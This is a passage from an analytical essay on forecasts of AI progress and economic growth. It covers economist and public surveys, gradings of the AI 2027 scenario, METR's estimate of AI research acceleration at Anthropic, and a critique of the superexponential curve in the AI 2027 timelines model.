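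The project member invites critics to give dates for a list of AI milestones, even dates centuries away. Krier's answers would show whether he expects weaker AI or slower adoption. If his dates matched the project's, the two sides could then discuss how long factories take to install robots and governments take to approve them. Records from other industries can help estimate both.

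## Economists' and the public's forecasts for a stated scenario

Asking critics for milestone dates helps separate doubts about AI from doubts about its economic effects. So does describing the technology and asking people what growth and employment would follow. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public in this way. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours. Only about 3 percent of the economists and AI experts invited finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and region.

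### Three descriptions of AI in 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030 and gave the probability that each would fit best.

| Scenario | Programming | Research | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Literature reviews as good as a capable doctoral student's | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
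| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Do the dishes as fast as people | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Better than any freelance programmer | Years of research take months or even days | Work in any home or factory in the world | 14.0% |

The scenario descriptions covered only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly companies would use it. An ability counted only if AI was as reliable as a human professional and cost no more. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6 percent chance, and the public gave it 18.1 percent.

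### What the economists forecast

The table gives the median economist's forecasts, first taking all scenarios into account and then assuming rapid progress. Growth is the annual average over the five years before the date shown.

| | Recent figure | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
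| Labor share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40% | 62% |

Other groups expected somewhat faster growth under rapid progress. For 2045–49, the superforecasters' median was 4 percent, the public's was 4.5 percent and the AI experts' was 5.3 percent. Every group's median was far below explosive growth of 30 percent.

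Economists expect much better AI but ordinary growth, and their answers are consistent. They forecast growth in 2025–29 of 2.0 percent under slow AI progress, 2.6 percent under moderate progress and 3.3 percent under rapid progress. Weighting these forecasts by the probability of each scenario gives 2.5 percent, the same as their overall forecast. Anyone who thinks 2.5 percent is too low therefore has to dispute either the probabilities or the growth expected in each scenario.

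The forecasts for 2050 are also consistent with each other. Under rapid progress, the median economist expects output per hour to grow 4 percent a year. The fall in participation from 59.3 to 55 percent lowers workforce growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year. If population and hours per worker stay constant, output grows about 3.6 percent a year, close to the 3.5 percent in the table.

These numbers are far from those in *AI 2040*, even allowing for the economists' uncertainty. Their 80 percent range for growth in 2045–49 under rapid progress is 1 to 7 percent.

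### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

The economist Tom Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic impact mostly disagree about how capable AI will become, and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance, a measure of spread, in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29. They combined the forecasts into one distribution, as if picking a scenario at random, then an economist, then a growth rate from the range that economist considered possible.

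| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about economic effects accounts for about 50 times as much of the variance as disagreement about AI's capabilities. Uncertainty that the economists share accounts for far more than either.

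The 0.3 percent is small largely because these economists expect AI to make little difference to growth. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between 7 and 20 percent. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, the difference between those probabilities changes a forecast by 0.13 points. If rapid progress raised growth to 30 percent, the same difference would change the forecast by more than 3.5 points, and disagreement about capabilities would matter a great deal. The result describes disagreement among these economists, so Cunningham could still be right about the dispute between economists and people who expect an explosion.

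Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could read the same scenario and imagine different technology. The problem is worse for forecasts of 2050, because the scenarios stop at the end of 2030. One economist may expect AI to stall after that and another may expect superintelligence by 2035, yet both give a forecast for "rapid progress". The survey also told respondents that an earlier panel had given the three scenarios probabilities of about 30, 48 and 22 percent, and this may have drawn respondents' own probabilities closer together.

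### Conditional forecasts in the literature

A published forecast usually rests on one set of assumptions, but readers often compare forecasts as if they answered the same question. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 30 (GATE).

Much of this range comes from different assumptions about the technology. Acemoglu's low figure reflects automation of fewer than 5 percent of tasks. Goldman Sachs gets 1.5 points from generative AI without robots, over a decade starting once most businesses have adopted it. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get 18 points by assuming that machines can do every task within 20 years. The three estimates are for different scenarios, so one person could accept all of them. Even Ege Erdil, the GATE paper's lead author, said he did not expect growth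 to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

The highest figures, Korinek and Suh's 18 percent and GATE's 30 percent, are total growth rates, unlike the other estimates. The extra growth is about 16 and 27 points. Some of the lower estimates measure productivity instead of output, and some cover Europe instead of the United States. The 14 estimates are also not all independent. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed that AI adds 1.5 points to productivity growth, based on earlier work that included the Goldman Sachs estimate. It then calculated the effects on output and inflation.

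To combine conditional forecasts into an overall one, a forecaster needs a probability for each condition. Suppose she sees a 10 percent chance that full automation will add 16 points and otherwise expects Acemoglu's 0.07. Her average forecast is about 1.7 points, but her median is 0.07. Both summarize her view accurately, but she could seem like an optimist or a skeptic depending on which one a reader sees.

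### Whether 3.5 percent fits rapid progress

Korinek and Suh's 18 percent and the economists' 3.5 percent are both conditional on very capable AI, so the gap between them is harder to attribute to different expectations about AI's capabilities. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms the best programmers, manages companies as well as highly competent chief executives and does almost any physical work. Yet growth of 3.5 percent would be unremarkable by historical standards. The United States last grew faster than that over a ten-year period in 1992–2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

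The economists' main explanation was that companies take a long time to use new technology well. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity noticeably. The economists also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an aging population, trade wars, and the possibility that AI would cause unrest or drive many people out of work.

This explanation is good enough for 2030. The forecast covers growth from 2025 to 2029, before the date the description gives for the AI, and 2025 was nearly over when the survey began. If the economy grew 2 percent in each of the first two years, it would have to grow 4.2 percent in each of the last three to average 3.3 percent.

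Under rapid progress, the economists expect generative AI to assist 24 percent of working hours in 2030, compared with 8 percent under slow progress. In their forecasts, output in 2030 is about 6.5 percent higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. In the "substantial change" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, companies use AI for 12 percent of all tasks in 2030, and output is 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI. Hours and tasks are different units, but the comparison suggests that the economists' growth forecast is only a little low for the amount of AI use they expect.

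The forecast for 2045–49 is harder to defend. By then companies would have had at least 14 years to adopt AI that could already do most work in 2030. Replacing people might save nothing at first, because the description allows AI to cost as much as a human professional, but AI has been getting cheaper so quickly that this obstacle should not last long. Physical work should not be a bottleneck either, since robots in this scenario can do it. The remaining obstacles would mainly be construction times, regulation, raw materials and customers who prefer people. These could slow growth for years, but economists would need to explain why these obstacles would still limit it to 3.5 percent in the late 2040s.

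The survey could also have missed a boom, because it asked about growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49 but not in the 15 years between, which include the whole explosion in *AI 2040*. A respondent who expected very fast growth in the 2030s and then a slowdown could have given these answers, though probably few had this in mind. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a related survey, asked about average growth from 2030 to 2050. Its economists' median was also 2.5 percent, but that was their overall forecast, not one for rapid progress.

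The other explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. Respondents entered their growth forecasts next to a graph of past growth, and Karger and colleagues accept that the graph may have influenced respondents too much. An economist who starts at 2.4 percent and adjusts upward may think 3.5 percent is a bold forecast. That adjustment may be too small if no technology from the period in the graph resembles the one in the scenario.

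Bottlenecks probably explain most of the 2030 forecast, and anchoring is a more serious concern for 2050. Researchers could test for anchoring cheaply by hiding the graph from a random half of respondents, or by asking them to estimate the cost of AI, its share of work and the speed of construction before asking about growth. Until someone does, the 3.5 percent forecast is good evidence of what economists believe but weaker evidence against a scenario with much faster growth.

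### Asking the public about inputs

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults through the polling company Morning Consult. To avoid anchoring on past growth, they asked about AI instead of growth: which of eight tasks it would be able to do as well as a skilled professional, how much people would use it, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a new occupation. They then put each person's answers into their model of the American economy.

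The median respondent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do six of the eight tasks, which ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent also expected people to use AI for 40 percent of the work it could do, about half of that use to be automation, and AI to cut the time a suitable task takes by a third. The median forecast was that a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

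| Result in 2030 | Median from the public's answers | Middle half of respondents | "Substantial change" scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with an economy without AI | 8.6% higher | 3–19% higher | 8.3% higher |
| Growth | 5.3% | 3–10% | 5.4% |
| Unemployment | 4.6% | 4–6% | 4.6% |

The match is close partly because the median respondent expected more capable AI than the scenario assumes but less automation, and these differences largely offset each other. Korinek and colleagues also kept the scenario's values for everything the survey didn't cover, such as how easily the economy can add capital. The match therefore doesn't mean that the public predicts 5.3 percent growth or agrees with the scenario. The results include only the 3,259 people who were asked about 2030 and answered all five questions.

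Turning the survey answers into model inputs also took some judgment. The question about time saved concerned today's AI, but the model uses the answer for 2030, which leaves out any improvement in between. The model counts each of the eight tasks AI might be able to do as about 12 percent of office and professional work, so six tasks make 71 percent. When the survey asked people in these occupations about their own jobs, the median answer was 27 percent. Using that figure for everyone would lower the gain in output from 8.6 percent to about 3 percent, since the gain is roughly proportional to the share of work AI can do.

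People's direct forecasts of growth are lower than their beliefs about AI would suggest. Those beliefs imply an output gain of 8.6 percent by 2030, which means average growth of about 3.7 percent in 2025–29 if the economy would otherwise grow 2 percent a year. The public's median forecast in the survey by Karger and colleagues was 2.4 percent, or 3.5 percent under rapid progress. The two surveys sampled different people more than five months apart, so changing views of AI could explain part of the gap. But people may also expect AI to do a lot of work without considering what that would mean for growth. Researchers could check this by asking the same people both kinds of question.

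## Scenario figures compared with what happened

The events of *AI 2027* begin in mid-2025, so some of its predictions can already be checked, unlike a forecast for 2050. The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario twice.

### Two gradings of *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the first grading, published in February, gave numerical predictions a "pace of progress". A pace of 1x means that events moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5x means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in October, while the scenario had a company reaching that value by June. The actual rise took about six months, compared with two or three in the scenario, and the AI Futures Project put the pace at 0.44x.

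| Measure at the end of 2025 or earlier | *AI 2027* | Actual | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1x |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 0.44x |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% | About 0.2x |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Central path of the April 2025 model | | 1.04x |
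| Computing power | | | Mostly about 1x |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | | | 0.17x |

The group put overall progress at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and most qualitative predictions were on pace. At that rate, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65 percent figure depends on how the group combined the scores. It averaged the category scores, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. That choice was reasonable, since the group considers computing power less central to the pace of AI progress than what AI can do with it. But a reader who preferred to average the individual predictions would have concluded that the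 scenario was nearly on schedule.

Individual scores can shift as much as the average. The time-horizon pace falls from 1.04x to 0.66x when the comparison uses the group's original published graph, which contained an error. On SWE-bench Verified, the group used Claude Opus 4.1's score of 74.5 percent, but *Checking in on AI-2027* gives the same model 80 percent and calls the prediction remarkably close. Anthropic got the higher score by letting the model try each problem several times and choosing the best attempt. A score of 74.5 percent is about a fifth of the way from 72 to 85, while 80 percent is about three fifths.

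In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. They had dropped the old benchmark and computing predictions, so the rise from 65 percent partly reflects the change in what was measured. For example, if five scores average 0.65 and one of them is 0.2, removing it raises the average to 0.76.

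By the group's account, revenue was ahead of the scenario by spring and valuations were roughly on trend. The scenario was furthest off on public attention to AI, which did not increase in the chosen survey. Some qualitative predictions also failed. For example, the scenario has China consolidating its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. The scenario was about right on China's lag, which it put at six months and one estimate put at about seven.

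The group calculates that progress at 75 percent of the scenario's pace would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027. That date is correct only if the scenario reaches this milestone around the end of 2026, a few months before the somewhat stronger superhuman coder of March 2027. The 20 months from April 2025 to the end of 2026 would then take about 27 months, ending in the summer of 2027.

### The low score for research speed-up

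The low pace of 0.17x for research speed-up is due in large part to a revised starting point, so it is less damaging than it looks to a scenario in which AI accelerates its own development. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* before METR published its experiment showing that AI slowed programmers down. They later decided that they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, and that the speed-up at the end of the year was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning.

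A hypothetical example shows how correcting the starting level changes the measured pace. Suppose a scenario starts with a speed-up of 1.2x and predicts 1.5x a year later. New evidence then shows that the speed-up was actually 1.0x at the start and 1.25x a year later. Measured from the original starting level, the actual gain was 0.05, or 17 percent of the predicted 0.3. Measured from the corrected level, it was 0.25, or 83 percent.

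The next gain of 0.3 would take about six years on the 17 percent reading and about 14 months on the 83 percent reading. The 83 percent reading is the better guide to how fast AI's contribution was growing. But a company that starts at a lower level still reaches any given speed-up later, even if it gains at the predicted rate.

Averaging the scores hides this kind of difference. Revenue at 1.2x and research speed-up at 0.17x average about 0.69x, the same as if both scored 0.69x. In the first case, AI earns money but barely helps researchers, so takeoff might be far off. In the second, the whole scenario is behind schedule.

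An average pace is also a weak basis for extrapolation. Progress in *AI 2027* speeds up because AI does more of the research, while most of the progress measured in the first grading came from people and chips. Reality could match the scenario through 2026 and then diverge from it completely if AI proved to be a poor researcher. The AI Futures Project expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

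### Other forecasts for the same period

*AI 2027* was not alone in underestimating revenue and overestimating public concern. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in careers in AI, forecast the end of 2025:

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
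| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue baseline was several months old, and the actual figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even threefold growth from that figure, the top of what many respondents expected, would have given only $19 billion. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was not skeptical about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts of the last 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since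 developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) can be checked over a longer period. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027. He expected training computation and algorithmic efficiency each to grow about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year. Effective compute, the product of the two, would then grow about tenfold a year.

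Nathan Delisle audited the essay in June 2025 by checking each of these drivers separately. He found the pace roughly supported, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. That scatter is large compared with one year of predicted growth in effective compute, which is one order of magnitude. An audit of a single model after one year therefore could not distinguish half the predicted pace from one and a half times it. Distinguishing them would require several models or several years of data.

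By mid-2026, investment was higher and revenue lower than in Aschenbrenner's essay. He had sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year at a single large company by then. That summer, Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached that rate only when their revenues were added together. Aschenbrenner also expected openly available models to become less competitive, but in mid-2026 the best of them were only months behind the leading models.

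Checking each driver separately avoids the problem of averaging and shows which part of an argument has held up. But it cannot show whether the essay's main date is right. Even if computing power and efficiency both grow exactly as Aschenbrenner expected, AI could still need a thousand times more of them to replace a researcher.

### Faster tasks and faster research

Fast scenarios depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which people measure in three ways that are easy to confuse. Task speed is how much sooner a programmer finishes a piece of work. Research speed is how much sooner a company finds the next improvement in its algorithms. Capability growth is how quickly the company's models get better, which also depends on computing power and data.

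Task speed is the only scenario figure that anyone has measured in randomized experiments. In early 2025, METR had open-source developers do some tasks with AI and some without. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), which is 0.84x the speed without it. A later experiment pointed to a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x.

That result is probably too low, partly because enthusiasts stayed away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the improvement, though conversations with participants suggested that AI helped more in early 2026 than a year before.

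Surveys at AI companies give much higher figures. Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding speed-up of 2x in one survey and later, in April 2026, an average of 4x. Individual estimates of the speed-up from Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30 to 700 percent. METR reviewed a risk report that relied on such a survey and objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. It also noted that people in its earlier research had estimated their own speed-up badly.

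The amount of code a company writes can be measured without relying on self-reports, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its code output had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa reasoned that if other work were a strict bottleneck and researchers had spent half their time coding, they could use at most twice as much code, even if writing it took no time. By this reasoning, an eightfold rise requires that extra code can partly replace other work.

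The table assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and now divide their time in the best possible way. It gives the coding speed that would produce eight times as much code, and how much more research each person would then get done.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speed-up | Gain in research per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 2.6x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 2.7x |
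| 1 | 8x | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 2.9x |

The coding speed-up is almost impossible to determine from the code, but the gain per researcher barely changes. This result is sensitive to its assumptions. At an elasticity of 1, the gain would be 1.7x if researchers had spent only a quarter of their time coding, or 2x if half of the new code were worthless. Kwa presents his assumptions and conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with them.

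Even a correct figure for each researcher would overstate how much research speeds up, because experiments also need computing power. If labor and computing have equal weight, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, 2.8 times as much labor makes algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of all progress, capability grows only about 1.3 times as fast. The same company could therefore accurately report 8x, 2.8x, 1.7x or 1.3x, depending on what it measures.

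### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on capability growth comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks with access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3x or 3x.

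The calculation behind this uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4.

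METR offers two explanations for that last drop. The index may have scored Anthropic's older models too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was and weaken the finding considerably. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would leave the finding mostly intact.

Capability growth can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that it sped up on three of four measures when companies began training models to reason at length. Growth did not change on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but thinks other causes were probably more important in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding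 Up the Teams Building AI*).

Readers have to trust METR's judgment on the 80 percent figure, the number that matters most to *AI 2027*, because outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and its account of the redactions is unusually open.

Anthropic's public statement in August had been more cautious, saying that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.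 The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with a range of 1.1 to 2.9, so a rule that depends on whether the estimate is above or below 2 needs a better measurement than anyone now has.

### Whether *AI 2027* is now ahead of schedule

Days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted METR's finding into a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. The update put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, although research speed-up had scored worse than most other measures in a grading three months earlier.

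The size of the lead depends on how the overall pace of progress is converted into the scenario's multipliers, which cover only algorithms. If algorithms supply half of progress and computing power grows as before, an overall pace of 1.7x requires algorithmic progress of 2.4x. According to the AI Futures Project, the scenario reaches 1.9x at the end of 2026 and jumps to 3x in January 2027, so it passes 2.4x only in January. On this conversion, reality would be about two months ahead instead of five. The lead could be larger, because new models take time to train and current research may therefore be faster than the index implies.

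With equal weights for labor and computing, algorithmic progress of 2.4x requires about 5.8 times as much research labor, about twice the 2.8x estimated from the code figures for the spring. If the gain over 1x doubled every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes for coding, growing from 2.8x to 5.8x would take about seven months. The figures are therefore just about compatible, if the code-based estimate was right and AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration.

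The finding was also a rare clean test of the AI Futures Model, which did badly. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration this large by November 2026. In response, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and now all of them expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, perhaps less than a year away.

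These revisions depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. One of the group's calculations assumes an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026 and 1.7x in November. On that assumption, the part due to AI grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. If that trend continued, the acceleration would reach 9.6x a year later. But if the all-developer figure of 1.4x is correct, taking 80 percent of the excess over 1x gives about 1.3x for November. The doubling time is then about ten months, and the acceleration would reach only 1.7x a year later. The faster trend would lead to something like the scenario's summer of 2027, while the slower one would look like an ordinary year of fast progress. METR's evidence favors the faster trend but doesn't exclude the slower one.

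The index also covers tasks with clear answers. Choosing a research direction, or noticing that an experiment measures the wrong thing, is harder to score, and companies have less data for training models to do it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, which gives the scenario some support, but people often discover a bottleneck only after removing the previous one.

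### Economic growth so far

None of this has yet changed world economic growth, which is still about 3 percent a year. Whether that counts against the scenarios depends on how much growth should have changed by now if they were right.

For the end of 2026, *AI 2027* describes a stock market up 30 percent in a year and turmoil among junior programmers, but no boom in output. *AI 2040* places its explosion in the 2030s and still has 62 percent of people in work in 2027. Both scenarios therefore lead one to expect a year of ordinary growth and employment.

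The AI industry is also still too small to have much effect on total world output. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, or about 0.17 percent of world output. Even if each dollar spent let customers produce three dollars' worth of additional goods, output would be only half a percent higher, and that gain would have built up over several years. Ordinary recessions and recoveries change growth by more than this.

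Building AI infrastructure may have added more to growth than using AI did. Investment counts as output when it happens, so the doubling of American AI investment to 1.4 percent of output could have added up to 0.7 percentage points to growth in total, minus what companies spent on imported equipment. If AI raised growth only through investment, that would be little evidence about whether it makes other businesses more productive.

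Experiments and workplace studies find productivity gains in some occupations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists improvements of 14 to 15 percent in customer support, 26 percent in software development and 50 percent in marketing output, with smaller gains on tasks that need deeper reasoning. By Hulten's rule, a 26 percent productivity gain across all software production would give American output a one-time increase of about 0.4 percent, because software is only about 2 percent of the economy. Large gains in a few occupations are therefore consistent with a barely visible change in national productivity.

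At the end of 2026, fast AI progress alongside ordinary economic growth is consistent with the scenarios and with most of the models. Moll and Imas expect this combination. In the simulation by Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the extra output in the extreme scenario appears after 2027, so the modest and extreme paths should look much alike today. The main exception is GATE's default run, which has 23 percent growth in 2027. Growth would have to rise sharply within months to match it.

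The economic evidence should become more useful around 2029, when AI revenue, if it follows its recent trend, would be so large that output, wages and employment would have to change. If AI research keeps accelerating until then but revenue stalls, that will be strong evidence for Moll and Imas's view that capable AI is not enough for fast growth. If revenue stays on trend, economists who forecast 2.5 percent growth will have to explain the source of that revenue.

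## When the model only restates the story

Until better evidence arrives around 2029, checks on a scenario's later years depend mostly on models. Such a check can be circular: the model's results match the scenario because its assumptions already contain the scenario's conclusion. Every model's results follow from its assumptions, so the source of the decisive assumption matters. If people would accept that assumption only because they already believe the story, the matching results give them no further reason to believe the story.

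A model can be circular because its equation produces the outcome almost regardless of the data, because its inputs are the scenario writers' own guesses, or because it leaves out whatever would contradict the result. The model behind the main date in *AI 2027* had all three problems to some degree.

### A curve that always reaches infinity

The AI Futures Project published a timelines model with *AI 2027* to explain why a superhuman coder might arrive in March 2027. The simpler of its two versions extended METR's time horizon, here the length of coding task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double. The forecasters gave 40 to 45 percent weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. On that curve, the first *n* doublings take

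4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks toward zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out that the date when those 45 months end doesn't depend on the starting horizon. One reader reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most common arrival date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

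A smaller change shows the same problem. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about 1.5 months of work, which is ten doublings away. The curve reaches that horizon in 29 months. Starting from a horizon one-sixteenth as long adds four doublings but delays the date by only about 5 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the delay would be 18 months.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI is, not on the date. A horizon 16 times lower would then start with a doubling time of 6.9 months, and the four extra doublings would take almost two years. This is a good answer to the nanosecond test but a weaker one to doubts about measurement. METR's tasks may be so much tidier than real work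 that the true horizon is a sixteenth of the measured one. In that case, forecasters would still observe a doubling time of 4.5 months, and the date on the curve would still move back by only 5 months.

The table shows how many months it takes to get from 15 minutes to a target if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. It leaves out AI's help with research, which the model added separately. In the last row, doubling number *n* takes 45/(*n* + 9) months.

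| Doubling times | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent longer each time | 72 | 168 | Never |
| Constant | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 10 percent shorter each time | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15 percent shorter each time | 24 | 28 | 30 |
| Shorter each time, but by less and less | 32 | 45 | Never |

The two targets come from the model's main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland, who disagreed 80-fold about what a superhuman coder would need. Constant doubling times would put their dates 28 months apart, but the model's curve puts them only 8 months apart.

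As the last row shows, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. Toby Ord, who studies the mathematics of AI that speeds up its own development, considers this kind of growth important and neglected. The second doubling in the last row takes 4.09 months, compared with 4.05 on the model's curve, so no one could tell the two apart from early data. The two curves reach Jurkovic's target only three months apart, so an early date doesn't require a curve that reaches infinity if the target is low. With Lifland's target, the gap is eight months.

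METR's 11 data points are consistent with very different forecasts. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fit about equally well. One gives an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gives a horizon of a few months. A wider set of six curves puts the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to the mid-2030s, or never. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have suited the project's own blog.

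### Reasons for expecting the curve

One argument for a curve that reaches infinity, which METR's researchers also made, is that the horizon has to become infinite if anyone builds AI that can do everything an expert can. The AI Futures Project adds that long tasks depend mainly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills for one long task also gets better at most other long tasks, so later doublings should be easier.

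Both arguments may be right, but the first rests on the assumption that the AI arrives. It gives a reason to expect the curve to bend upward before then, but not to expect the bend soon. A forecaster who uses the argument to justify the curve, and then uses the curve as evidence that such AI is near, is reasoning in a circle. The date comes from the 10 percent figure, and the original write-up gave little support for that number or any range around it.

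Near its end, the curve goes from a horizon of 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, even before counting AI's help with research. A company's chips, data and staff would hardly change in that time, so almost all of the gain would have to come from general skills carrying over to longer tasks. Nobody has measured whether they carry over that well.

The AI Futures Project concedes that its thinking on this was underdeveloped when it published the model, and that one of its supporting arguments was wrong. It still concluded that it should have given the accelerating curve more than 45 percent of the weight.

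### Guesses and an error in the code

The model also multiplied the pace of research by AI's contribution, which in Lifland's median case rose from 1.1x at the start to 8.5x with a superhuman coder. When titotal ran this part backward to 2022, the multiplier was about 0.6x, which would mean AI was slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent in 2022–24.

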